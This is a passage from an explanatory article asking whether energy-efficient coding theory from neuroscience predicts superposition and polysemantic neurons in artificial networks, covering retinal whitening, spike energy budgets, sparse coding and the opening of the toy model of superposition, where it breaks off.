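# Can energy-efficient coding theory predict superposition and polysemanticity in neural networks?

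## What are superposition, polysemanticity and an efficient code?

Efficient coding is the neuroscience hypothesis that neurons respond as they do because those responses carry the information an animal needs using as few resources as possible. The psychologist Fred Attneave and the physiologist Horace Barlow developed it in the 1950s and early 1960s, using Claude Shannon's information theory. Superposition is a newer idea about artificial neural networks, the layered programs behind image classifiers and language models. A network in superposition stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which each respond to several unrelated things.

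Both ideas explain what a neuron responds to as a way of using a limited resource efficiently. The limited resource may differ between them, though, and a theory developed for eyes and ears can predict what a language model's neurons represent only if the same resource is limited in both.

### Neurons, features and directions

An artificial neuron computes one number, its activation. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually passes the result through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer of width $m$ is a set of $m$ neurons that operate in parallel. For each input, their activations form the activation vector $h$, a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A population of biological neurons can be described the same way, with firing rates in place of activations, except that a firing rate cannot be negative.

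A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". This definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which gave the field most of its vocabulary, considers three working definitions and commits to none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires more than a correlation, saying that changing the feature inside the network should also change the network's behaviour in the corresponding way.

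Most of the theory assumes that each feature $i$ has its own direction $w_i$ in activation space, and that the activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions:

$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\,w_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$, which is zero when the feature is absent. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have also found representations with other shapes, such as days of the week arranged in a circle.

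The activation of neuron $k$ is the $k$-th entry of that sum, $h_k=\sum_i f_i w_{ik}$. The neuron is monosemantic if only one feature has a sizeable $w_{ik}$, and polysemantic if several unrelated features do. Neuroscientists use a related term, mixed selectivity, for neurons that respond to combinations of task variables. The $w_{ik}$ of a trained network aren't known, so people often judge a neuron by the inputs that excite it most, but this is weak evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which coherent-looking patterns appeared among the top inputs for random directions about as often as for real neurons.

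Polysemanticity makes it harder for interpretability researchers to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. If every neuron were monosemantic, they could follow a computation, or watch for a dangerous one, neuron by neuron. With polysemantic neurons, they must first identify the features, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the activations from a few active units.

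### Superposition

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for $m$ mutually perpendicular directions and no more. When features outnumber dimensions, some directions must overlap, and the overlap causes trouble at the point of reading. The obvious way to read feature $i$ is to take the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$, which gives

$$\langle w_i,h\rangle=\|w_i\|^2 f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i,w_j\rangle f_j .$$

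The first term is the signal. The sum after it is interference from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to $w_i$.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, turned this into a definition with two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if

1. the direction of each feature in the set overlaps with that of at least one other (their dot product is not zero), and
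2. some decoder, meaning a function from $h$ back to the feature values, recovers every feature in the set to a stated accuracy.

The accuracy measure is $R^2$, which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. It equals 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average. The recoverability condition excludes layers whose features overlap so much that a decoder can't tell them apart. A few overlapping features in a layer with more dimensions than features would also satisfy the definition, but Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" only when there are more features than dimensions, which is the case that matters most for an argument about scarcity.

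Shi and colleagues work out an example that shows why the decoder needs to be stated. Two features share a single dimension. Each is present (value 1) with probability $p$, independently of the other, and they point in opposite directions, so that $h=f_1-f_2$. A ReLU decoder reads $f_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. It errs only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$, so it scores $R^2=1-p/(1-p)$, or about 0.95 at $p=0.05$. The best linear decoder of the same code scores exactly 0.5, however rare the features are. Someone who tested the layer with a linear probe might conclude that it had lost half of each feature, when it had kept nearly all of it.

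When superposition represents more features than there are neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. Every feature direction needs at least one nonzero entry, so with more directions than neurons, at least two features must share a neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this pigeonhole argument and places superposition in the regime where the number of active features is much smaller than the number of neurons, which is itself much smaller than the total number of features.

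### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The implication does not run the other way. Take two features and two neurons, with $w_1=(1,0)$ for French and $w_2=(0,1)$ for dogs. Each neuron has one meaning. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to $w_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $w_2=(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. The activation vector becomes

$$h=\left(\frac{f_1-f_2}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

The second neuron now rises for both French and dogs, while the first rises for French and falls for dogs. Anyone inspecting them would call both polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. Adding the two activations and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives exactly $f_1$, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives $f_2$. The features fail the overlap condition, so the layer is not in superposition.

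The same is true of any rotation $R$, by any angle and in any number of dimensions. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, and another rotation undoes it. If the next step in the network multiplies $h$ by a weight matrix $V$, then a network with rotated activations $Rh$ and weights $VR^{-1}$ computes the same thing. The rotation changes only the responses of individual neurons. The layer still contains the same information, and a linear reader can extract everything from it that it could before.

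So a count of polysemantic neurons does not show that a network is short of dimensions. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons are widespread in language models, but that superposition remains a hypothesis about their cause. Polysemanticity can also arise in networks with at least as many neurons as features.

### What singles out the neuron axes

If rotating the activations never affected what the network could compute, there would be no reason to expect an individual neuron to mean anything. But it often does, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which breaks the symmetry. Suppose the input mentions a dog and is not in French. On the original axes, $h=(0,1)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. On the rotated axes, $h\approx(-0.71,\,0.71)$, and the ReLU sets the negative entry to zero. The readout that was correct without the ReLU now returns one half for French and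 one half for dogs.

Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis when something in the architecture makes its axes special in this way, but that features don't necessarily line up with those axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which axes must at least agree between networks. If a task really uses the nonlinearity on every axis, two networks whose representations correspond even loosely on both sides of that nonlinearity must correspond axis by axis.

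Biological neurons are further restricted because they cannot fire at a negative rate such as $-0.71$. A brain could hold the rotated code only by giving the first neuron a constant background rate that dogs would lower, and this background firing would continually use energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) argues theoretically that nonnegative firing and energy efficiency together make individual neurons selective for single factors.

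A penalty summed over neurons can also favour the neuron axes, depending on its form. When exactly one feature is present with value 1, the rotation leaves the sum of squared activations at 1, because that sum is the squared length of $h$. The sum of absolute activations rises from 1 to about 1.41. So in this example a penalty on absolute activations favours the neuron axes, but a penalty on squared activations, with no other constraint, does not.

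Some parts of a network have no such operation. The usual example is the residual stream of a transformer, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez and colleagues describe its axes as arbitrary, which now looks slightly too strong. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of 12 language models. They matched each unit of one model to its best-correlated unit in another, measured the correlation on fresh sentences, and repeated the procedure after a random rotation. Most of the agreement between models survived the rotation, but the average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, and it fell in all 12 pairs of models. Matches with brain scans of people reading the same sentences also fell, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. An optimised rotation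 did better than the original axes. The effect may come from Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts its steps coordinate by coordinate.

### What "efficient" has to specify

We can derive predictions from the claim that a code is efficient only after specifying what the code must transmit and which resource is limited. *Bayesian efficient coding* (Park and Pillow, 2026) defines an efficient code using four components: the distribution of stimuli, a model of how neurons encode them, a limit on some neural resource, and a loss function that scores what a reader can infer from the response. *Adaptation Properties Allow Identification of Optimized Neural Codes* (Rast and Drugowitsch, 2020) gives nearly the same list. Without a resource limit, the problem often has no sensible solution, because a neuron could reach any accuracy by firing enough spikes.

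Which code is most efficient depends as much on the loss function as on the resource limit. Park and Pillow compare three ways of encoding a pair of quantities. The encodings leave a reader with different uncertainties (standard deviations) about each quantity.

| Uncertainty about the two quantities | Product | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | **10** | 11 | 101 |
| 2 and 7 | 14 | **9** | 53 |
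| 5 and 5 | 25 | 10 | **50** |

Barlow's criterion was to maximise information, which here means minimising the product. This selects the code that gives no new information about one of the two quantities. Minimising the sum selects a second code and minimising the sum of squares a third, so which code is efficient depends on the criterion.

Papers differ on whether the definition of an efficient code should include energy. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* warns against confusing information-theoretic efficiency with saving energy. Koren and Panzeri (2026), in *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, include metabolic cost in the function that the code minimises, and show that this changes the best code. A broad definition, conveying the needed information with the least use of some resource, covers both senses as long as one names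 the resource. Shi and colleagues ask that claims about superposition name it too, because reading many features out of a narrow layer saves width but leaves the effect on precision, parameters and arithmetic open.

Five resources come up again and again in the two literatures:

- Width, the number of neurons $m$. *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016) holds this fixed, together with the total spike rate, and derives the best population of neurons under both limits.
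- Activity, or how strongly and how often neurons fire. Every spike costs a brain energy.
- The fixed cost of having a neuron at all. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) points out that neurons spend energy on keeping up their ionic gradients, apart from what they spend on signalling.
- Weights, meaning the number or size of the connections. A narrow layer can still be expensive here, because a linear readout of $d$ features from $m$ neurons takes $md$ numbers.
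- Precision, or its biological counterpart, noise. If activations range from $-R$ to $R$ and a reader can distinguish steps of size $\delta$, then $m$ neurons have at most $(1+2R/\delta)^m$ distinguishable states. With unlimited precision a single neuron could hold everything, so a shortage of width only bites when precision is finite. In brains, according to *How Do Efficient Coding Strategies Depend on Origins of Noise*, noise also determines which coding strategies work best.

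A brain has to spend resources on all five, but an ordinary artificial network does not. Its designers choose the width in advance, and a standard dense layer computes every neuron on every input, even when the result is zero. Activity carries essentially no penalty unless someone adds one during training. This difference is the main reason to doubt that a theory of energy-efficient brains applies unchanged to language models.

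### Three kinds of sparsity

The word "sparse" turns up in nearly every argument about these codes, with three different meanings.

Feature sparsity means that each feature is absent from most inputs. It depends on the data and on what one counts as a feature. Superposition worked in the one-dimensional example because the features were sparse, meaning $p$ was small. Activation sparsity is a property of the code, and means that few neurons are active on any one input. Weight sparsity means that most connection weights in the network are zero.

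Feature sparsity and activation sparsity are easy to confuse, and Barez and colleagues warn that a small number of active features does not make the hidden state sparse. Suppose that only one feature out of ten thousand is present, and that its direction has equal entries on all $m$ neurons. Every neuron in the layer is then active. Weight sparsity guarantees neither feature sparsity nor activation sparsity, since a neuron with only two incoming connections may still fire on every input. An activity penalty can make activations sparser and pruning can make weights sparser, but neither changes how often a feature such as French text occurs in the training data.

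## What did efficiency predict about sensory neurons?

Efficient coding began with the observation that most of what reaches the eye is predictable from the rest. Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, measured this predictability with a guessing game. The picture, divided into 4,000 cells, showed a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk against a white wall. Players went through the cells row by row, guessing the colour of each until they were right. Blind guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but six players each made between 13 and 26, mostly where something changed, such as the edge of the desk or the shoulder of the bottle. From these errors, Attneave estimated that the picture held between 34 and 156 bits out of a possible 6,340, making it at least 97.5% redundant. In another experiment, 80 people copied outline shapes using only ten dots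 per shape, and they put most of the dots where the outline bent most sharply.

Attneave concluded that a major function of perception is to strip away redundancy and describe the scene more economically. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) asked what this would mean for neurons. He compared it with a rival idea, that sensory neurons detect "passwords", stimuli with a special significance for the animal. For instance, some cells in a frog's retina respond best to the small moving objects that frogs snap at. Barlow thought both ideas could be true. We would predict what a neuron responds to from the animal's behaviour if the neuron detects passwords, but from the statistics of the animal's surroundings if it reduces redundancy.

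His version of the redundancy hypothesis was that each relay on the way to the brain recodes its messages so that redundancy falls and little information is lost. To make this precise, he divided time into short intervals in which a nerve fibre either fires or doesn't. If $F$ fibres each have $T$ intervals per second and fire in a fraction $p$ of them, the most information they can carry is

$$C=F\,T\,H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

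Redundancy is the unused fraction of $C$. A relay can reduce redundancy without losing information by using fewer fibres, which saves width, or by firing the same fibres less often, which saves activity. The 1961 hypothesis allowed either, and much of the later disagreement about efficient codes is about which of them the nervous system does.

### A fly's neuron uses its whole range

Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, separates two sources of redundancy. A code wastes capacity if it uses some response levels much more often than others, or if one response can be predicted from another. In written English, unequal letter frequencies waste about 15% of the capacity, and dependence between letters wastes about 55%.

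Simon Laughlin tested the part about response levels in 1981, on the large monopolar cells of the blowfly's compound eye. These cells respond to contrast, which is how far the light at a point departs from the local average, with a graded voltage instead of spikes. Each cell can produce only a small number of distinguishable voltages. If the cell is too sensitive, ordinary contrasts drive it to its maximum voltage, so its response no longer distinguishes them. If it isn't sensitive enough, it rarely uses its upper levels. When noise is small, the cell transmits the most information by using every level equally often.

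That condition determines the whole response curve. Let $c$ be the contrast, with probability density $P(c)$, and let $g(c)$ be the response, which rises with $c$ from zero to $o_{\max}$. A small range of contrasts $dc$ maps onto a small range of responses $do$, and the two must have the same probability, so $P(o)\,do=P(c)\,dc$. If all responses are equally likely, then $P(o)=1/o_{\max}$ and

$$g(c)=o_{\max}\int_{-1}^{c}P(c')\,dc'.$$

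The best response curve is the cumulative distribution of the contrasts the fly encounters. It is steepest around the most common contrasts, where telling small differences apart helps the fly most.

Laughlin measured $P(c)$ from horizontal scans of dry woodland and lakeside vegetation. He then recorded the cells' responses to sudden increases and decreases of light around a steady background. The averaged responses fell close to the predicted curve. The scene measurements alone determined the curve's shape, which left little room to adjust it to fit the responses.

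Laughlin's result concerns how a neuron should represent contrast, given that it represents contrast. It also assumes that the neuron is limited by its voltage range. *Efficient Neural Codes under Metabolic Constraints* derives a family of optimal response curves that depend on the noise and the energy budget, and Laughlin's curve is a special case. The match between his curve and the measured responses suggests that voltage range was a tighter limit than energy for this cell in bright light, though the experiment did not vary the energy supply.

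### The retina removes correlations, or averages

Redundancy between neurons is the larger problem in vision, because neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness. Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich worked out how an efficient retina should handle this redundancy. They treated an image as a mixture of light-and-dark gratings, where finer gratings have a higher spatial frequency $\nu$, measured in cycles per degree of visual angle. In natural scenes, the power $S(\nu)$ at each frequency falls roughly as $1/\nu^2$, so coarse gratings dominate. This imbalance reflects the correlation between neighbouring points, and a filter removes the correlation if it amplifies each frequency in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S(\nu)}$, or roughly $\nu$. Engineers call this whitening, because the output has equal power at every frequency, as white noise does.

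Whitening becomes harmful when the input is noisy. Light arrives as separate photons, and their random arrival adds noise with about equal power at all frequencies. A filter that keeps amplifying finer and finer gratings ends up amplifying mainly noise. Atick therefore puts a smoothing stage before the whitening stage. If $N^2$ is the power of the input noise and $N_0^2$ the power of the noise that the retina's own synapses add after smoothing, then the overall gain, leaving out the blur of the eye's optics, is proportional to

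$$G(\nu)=\sqrt{\frac{S(\nu)}{S(\nu)+N^2}}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{S(\nu)+N_0^2}}.$$

The first factor, smoothing, is close to 1 where the signal is much stronger than the noise and close to 0 where the signal is much weaker. The second factor, whitening, levels off once the signal falls below the synaptic noise. If both noise powers equal 1, the gain is about 0.10 for a coarse grating with signal power 100, 0.50 where the signal power is 1, and about 0.10 where it is 0.01. So the retina should suppress the coarsest gratings, which are predictable, and the finest ones, which are mostly noise.

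As the light fades, the signal drops below the noise at coarser and coarser gratings, so the filter's peak moves to lower frequencies until the filter only averages. This changes the receptive fields of ganglion cells, which send the retina's output to the brain. A cell's receptive field is the patch of the retina that affects its firing. In bright light, the cell subtracts the light in a surrounding ring from the light at the centre of this patch, which removes what the two have in common, but in dim light it adds up the light over an area.

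Recordings from cats and macaques show this change. Atick also tested the theory quantitatively by comparing the predicted curves with measurements of the faintest gratings people can see, taken at light levels a factor of ten apart. The curves fit the data well at all levels with the same constants. He calls this a parameter-free prediction, which is a little generous, since he had to set several constants, including the strength of the noise. The smoothing factor also comes from a separate criterion for suppressing noise, which he adopted without strong experimental evidence. The agreement at low frequencies is a cleaner test of redundancy reduction, because the statistics of natural scenes fix the slope of the filter there. Direct recordings later supported the theory. In 1996 Yang Dan, Atick and Clay Reid showed movies of natural scenes to cats and found decorrelated responses in the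 relay station between the retina and the cortex. Doi and colleagues (2012) compared real ganglion cells with an optimal model under the same noise and biological constraints, and put the cells' efficiency at about 80%.

None of this determines what an individual cell should respond to. If the retina's outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, their covariance matrix is the identity $I$. Applying any rotation $Q$ to the outputs leaves this matrix unchanged, since $QIQ^{\top}=I$, and changes only the responses of individual cells, as with the French and dog neurons. Atick obtains a receptive field for a single cell only by assuming that all cells have the same field, centred on different points, and he notes that the theory predicts the filter of the whole population.

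### How often should a neuron fire?

The fly and retina models limit the range of responses and the noise, but they don't account for the energy used by firing. Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, included this energy and found that the code with the largest capacity is then generally not the best. This can be derived in a few lines for a neuron that either fires or stays silent.

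Let the neuron fire with probability $p$ in each interval, independently of its past and of other neurons. Let an interval of silence cost one unit of energy and an interval of firing cost $r$ units. The neuron then carries $H(p)$ bits per interval at an average cost of

$$E(p)=(1-p)+rp=1+(r-1)p.$$

To get the most information from each unit of energy, we maximise $H(p)/E(p)$. At the maximum the derivative is zero, which means $H'(p)E(p)=H(p)E'(p)$, or

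$$\bigl[1+(r-1)p\bigr]\log\frac{1-p}{p}=(r-1)\bigl[-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)\bigr].$$

The terms in $p\log p$ and $p\log(1-p)$ cancel when we multiply this out, leaving $\log p=r\log(1-p)$. Therefore

$$p=(1-p)^r .$$

If firing uses no more energy than silence, the best $p$ is one half, which also gives the most bits per neuron. As firing uses more energy, the best $p$ falls.

| Cost of firing, $r$ | Best $p$ | Bits per interval | Energy per interval | Bits per unit of energy | The same, at $p=0.5$ |
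|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.65 | 2.5 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.21 | 4.3 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

Saving energy this way requires more neurons. To send 100 bits per interval when $r=100$, a population could use 100 neurons that fire half the time, or about 470 neurons that fire 3.3% of the time. The larger population uses 40% as much energy. When spikes use a lot of energy, it can therefore be efficient to have more neurons than the information strictly requires. Superposition, by contrast, is supposed to come from having too few neurons for the features, so a theorist can't simply substitute a shortage of energy for a shortage of neurons.

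An energy limit also predicts how often a neuron should use each of its firing rates. Treves, Panzeri and colleagues (1999) explain that if the average number of spikes is fixed and there is no noise, a neuron carries the most information when its spike counts follow an exponential distribution, in which higher counts are progressively rarer. The fly's cell should instead use all levels equally, because that prediction assumes a fixed range and no energy limit. Roland Baddeley and colleagues reported roughly exponential distributions in the visual cortex of cats and in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, an area involved in recognising objects. Later recordings from inferotemporal cortex found that the exponential fitted only a minority of neurons. Gonzalo de Polavieja replied that the exponential is the right prediction only without noise, and that a version of the theory with noise could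 account for the data. This defence is fair, but it makes the theory easier to fit to data and so harder to refute.

### What does a spike cost a brain?

To find the value of $r$ in the formula for $p$, we need to know how brains spend energy. A spike lets ions flow across cell membranes, and the cell uses ATP as fuel to pump them back. Schreiber et al. (2002) cite an estimate that sending one bit across one synapse in the blowfly's retina takes more than 100,000 ATP molecules.

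In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated how much energy rodent brains use for signalling. They attributed 47% of it to spikes, 34% to the effects of the transmitter glutamate on receiving cells, and 13% to maintaining the resting potential, which keeps neurons ready to fire. They predicted that an energy-efficient brain would have at most 15% of its neurons active at once.

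This budget assumed that a spike lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium, as it does in the squid giant axon, but later measurements in mammalian cortex gave a factor of only 1.24. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) used the new value, which lowered the share of spikes to 21% and raised that of receptors on receiving cells to 50%. Most of the energy a spike requires is therefore used in the cells that receive it, so a spike that reaches many synapses needs more energy than one that reaches few. A model that penalises total activity leaves out this difference, because it applies the same penalty to every neuron's spikes.

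The human cortex seems to be under tighter limits. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) estimated the cortex's energy use from its glucose consumption, then subtracted what it needs for resting potentials and for upkeep unrelated to signalling. This left about 13% for spikes. At 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike, that is enough for each neuron to fire an average of 0.16 times per second. Neurons that take part in a task can fire far faster. If a strong signal is ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, the cortex has enough energy for only one neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, with all the others silent. When Lennie chose every uncertain number so that spikes would use less energy, the average rose to 0.94 per second.

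Lennie's estimate used the rodent budget's figure for the energy needed to conduct a spike, so it needs the same correction. Conduction made up about 39% of the energy used per spike. Multiplying that part by 1.24/4 raises the average firing rate that the energy supply can sustain from 0.16 to a little over 0.2 spikes per second, and the fraction of active neurons to roughly one in 220, which is still very low.

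A burst of ten spikes uses more than 100 times as much energy as holding the resting potential for the same 200 milliseconds. Following Levy and Baxter, Lennie calculates that at this ratio it is most efficient for about 3% of neurons to be active. That is ten times the share that the energy supply can support across the whole cortex, so if 3% of the neurons in each working region were firing strongly, less than a tenth of the cortex could work at once. He suggests that brains need attention partly because they have to direct a fixed supply of energy to the regions that need it. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a flickering display, and he estimates that between one in 63 and one in 25 neurons there is active.

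The best $p$ is 3% if we count only the energy that an idle neuron uses to maintain its own resting potential. If we instead divide among the neurons all the energy that the cortex uses for purposes other than spikes, including upkeep and the support cells called glia, the energy attributed to an idle neuron triples. On Lennie's figures, $r$ then falls from about 140 to about 47, and the best $p$ rises to about 6%. When each idle neuron uses more energy, it is more efficient to have fewer neurons and use each one more.

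### Energy alone does not choose the meanings

The budgets and the formula concern how many neurons fire, but they don't specify what each neuron fires for. For example, suppose four scenes are equally common: a dog indoors, a dog outdoors, a cat indoors and a cat outdoors. One code has a neuron each for dog, cat, indoors and outdoors, and exactly two fire for each scene. A second code swaps the activity patterns for "dog outdoors" and "cat outdoors" and keeps the other two patterns the same.

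| Scene | Separate code | Exchanged code |
|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Dog outdoors | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Cat indoors | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Cat outdoors | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |

In the exchanged code, the first neuron is mixed, firing for a dog indoors or a cat outdoors. Each scene still produces two spikes and every neuron still fires half the time, so the code uses the same energy as before. It also carries the same information, because the four neurons still identify the scene exactly.

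The codes differ in how easily another neuron can use them. A downstream neuron that takes a weighted sum and applies a threshold can detect "dog" in the separate code from the first neuron alone. It can't detect "dog" in the exchanged code, where "dog" means that the first and third neurons agree, because no choice of weights makes a thresholded sum detect agreement. Entropy doesn't measure how hard a code is to read. Models in which penalizing energy use does make neurons selective also require the code to be easy to read, typically by a linear decoder that must recover each source.

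### Sparse coding

In the decades after 1961, Barlow came to favour saving impulses over saving fibres. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), he proposed that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. He later wrote in *Redundancy reduction revisited* that the original hypothesis had overemphasised compression and economy in the number of neurons. The anatomy of vision had always been hard to reconcile with that kind of economy, since each eye sends about a million fibres towards the brain, while the primary visual cortex (V1), which receives the signals, has well over a hundred million neurons.

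Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996) turned the preference for few active neurons into a learning procedure in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties*. They described a small patch of an image $x$ as a weighted sum of patterns $\phi_i$ from a dictionary, with coefficients $a_i$ that stand for the activities of neurons. The procedure looks for the dictionary and the coefficients that minimise

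$$\Bigl\|x-\sum_i a_i\phi_i\Bigr\|^2+\lambda\sum_i C(a_i).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, for which they tried several functions, including $C(a)=|a|$ and $C(a)=\log(1+a^2)$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much error is accepted for a given reduction in activity.

These penalties favour using few coefficients, which a squared penalty would not. Suppose a dictionary has three patterns in two dimensions, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and the input is $(1,1)$. The third pattern can reproduce this input alone with a coefficient of about 1.41. The first two can reproduce it together with coefficients of 1 each, and all three can reproduce it with coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71. The sums of absolute values are 1.41, 2 and 1.71, so the absolute-value penalty favours the third pattern alone. The sums of squares are 2, 2 and 1, so a squared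 penalty would favour using all three.

Learning alternates between two steps. In the inference step, the dictionary stays fixed and the coefficients for the current patch move downhill on the objective:

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}\;\propto\;\langle\phi_i,x\rangle-\sum_j\langle\phi_i,\phi_j\rangle a_j-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,C'(a_i).$$

The first term drives unit $i$ according to how well its pattern matches the patch. The sum subtracts what the active units already account for, so units with overlapping patterns compete. For $j\neq i$, the dot products in the sum are the same ones that produced interference when a reader projected the activation vector onto each feature direction, but here the competition works to cancel that interference. The last term pushes weak coefficients towards zero.

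In the dictionary step, the coefficients stay fixed and each pattern moves towards the part of the image that the reconstruction missed, in proportion to its own activity:

$$\Delta\phi_i\;\propto\;\Bigl\langle a_i\Bigl(x-\sum_j a_j\phi_j\Bigr)\Bigr\rangle,$$

where the outer brackets mean an average over many patches. The procedure also has to control the length of the patterns. Otherwise they would grow without limit, because longer patterns allow smaller coefficients and so a smaller penalty for the same reconstruction.

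Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from nature photographs. They first filtered the images to amplify fine detail but suppress the very finest, much as the retina does. Most of the learned patterns looked like short bars or edges, each with its own position, orientation and width. Simple cells in V1 have receptive fields with these three properties. Principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated patterns without favoring sparse ones, gives patterns that spread over the entire patch.

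Some codes for natural images need far fewer active units than others that are equally decorrelated, and the sparsity penalty favors them. This works because natural images consist of a few edges at a time. The dictionary can hold more patterns than there are pixels, so the method can recover more features than the input has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder does the same for the activations of a neural network.

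The dictionary rule is also simple enough that synapses could implement something like it. In *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, the weight from input $i$ to unit $j$ changes in proportion to the activity of unit $j$ times the part of input $i$ that the units together fail to reconstruct. This rule has the same form as Olshausen and Field's, but the activities come from a single pass through the network instead of a search for sparse coefficients. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch trained networks this way on sounds and images that another model had already processed. Their networks generally kept less information about the input for each unit of information about the task than equally sparse networks trained by backpropagation, with slightly lower accuracy on some datasets. Shallow backpropagation networks with no negative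 weights did about as well on this measure, so that restriction may account for much of the advantage. The measure is a proxy for energy use, and nobody has converted it into ATP.

### Is the visual cortex sparse for this reason?

William Vinje and Jack Gallant tested the sparse coding account in *Sparse coding and decorrelation in primary visual cortex during natural vision* (2000). They recorded from V1 neurons in awake macaques while showing them natural scenes through windows one to four times the diameter of the neuron's receptive field. The part of the scene outside the receptive field doesn't make a neuron fire by itself, but it can change the neuron's response to what is inside. If V1 works like the inference step above, other neurons should account for part of the image when the window is wider, leaving each neuron less of it to represent.

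Their measure of sparseness, for responses $r_1,\dots,r_n$ to $n$ frames of a movie, was

$$s=\frac{1-\bigl(\sum_k r_k/n\bigr)^2\big/\sum_k r_k^2/n}{1-1/n}.$$

Sparseness is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every frame and 1 for a neuron that responds to a single frame. With ten frames, a neuron that responds equally to five and not to the rest scores 0.56. As the window grew, sparseness increased and the responses of pairs of neurons became less alike. Sparse coding predicts both changes, but they don't show that V1 is as sparse as it could be, since there was no optimum to compare the values with.

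In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009), Pietro Berkes, Ben White and József Fiser tested sparse coding without needing to know the optimal level of sparseness. They argued that if the cortex learns to be sparse, its responses to natural movies should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience. In ferrets, the responses became less sparse. In rats, responses were sparser under anaesthesia than during wakefulness, which is hard to explain if a working cortex actively makes its responses sparse.

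Joel Zylberberg and Michael DeWeese answered the developmental part in 2013 with simulations. In some sparse coding models, each neuron also adjusts itself to keep its average firing rate near a target. If the neurons in such a network start out firing below their target rate, the network's activity can become less sparse during learning, even as its receptive fields come to match those of adult V1. The simulations show that the ferret data are compatible with sparse coding, and that a rise or fall in sparseness is weak evidence about what the cortex optimises. They don't explain the results under anaesthesia.

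The shapes of the receptive fields are better evidence, because the model produces them without using any neural data, but they don't show that saving energy is the cause. Hans van Hateren and Dan Ruderman (1998) searched natural videos for components that were as statistically independent as possible, without penalizing activity, and obtained filters that also resembled those of simple cells in cats. The independent components of natural images are rarely active, so limiting impulses and maximizing independence produce nearly the same model neurons.

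## When does a shortage of dimensions produce superposition?

Olshausen and Field penalised activity and could make their dictionary as large as they liked. The standard model of superposition instead fixes the number of dimensions and doesn't penalise activity, so if features share dimensions in that model, saving energy can't be the reason.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues made up the data as well as the network, so that they would know the true features. Their model has four steps:

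1. Draw the values of $d$ independent features. Each $f_i$ is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Compress them into $m<d$ dimensions with $h=Wf$. Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the feature's direction $w_i$.
3. Read the features back with $\hat f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$. This readout is "tied", meaning that it reads each feature along the same direction that stored it.
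4. Adjust $W$ and the biases $b$ to minimise the average of $\sum_i I_i(f_i-\hat f_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

A bias can output the average value of a feature the network has dropped, and a negative bias can cut off weak interference with a feature it has kept.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. To see why, consider inputs in which exactly one feature is present, with value 1. If all features are equally important and the biases are zero, the error summed over these inputs is

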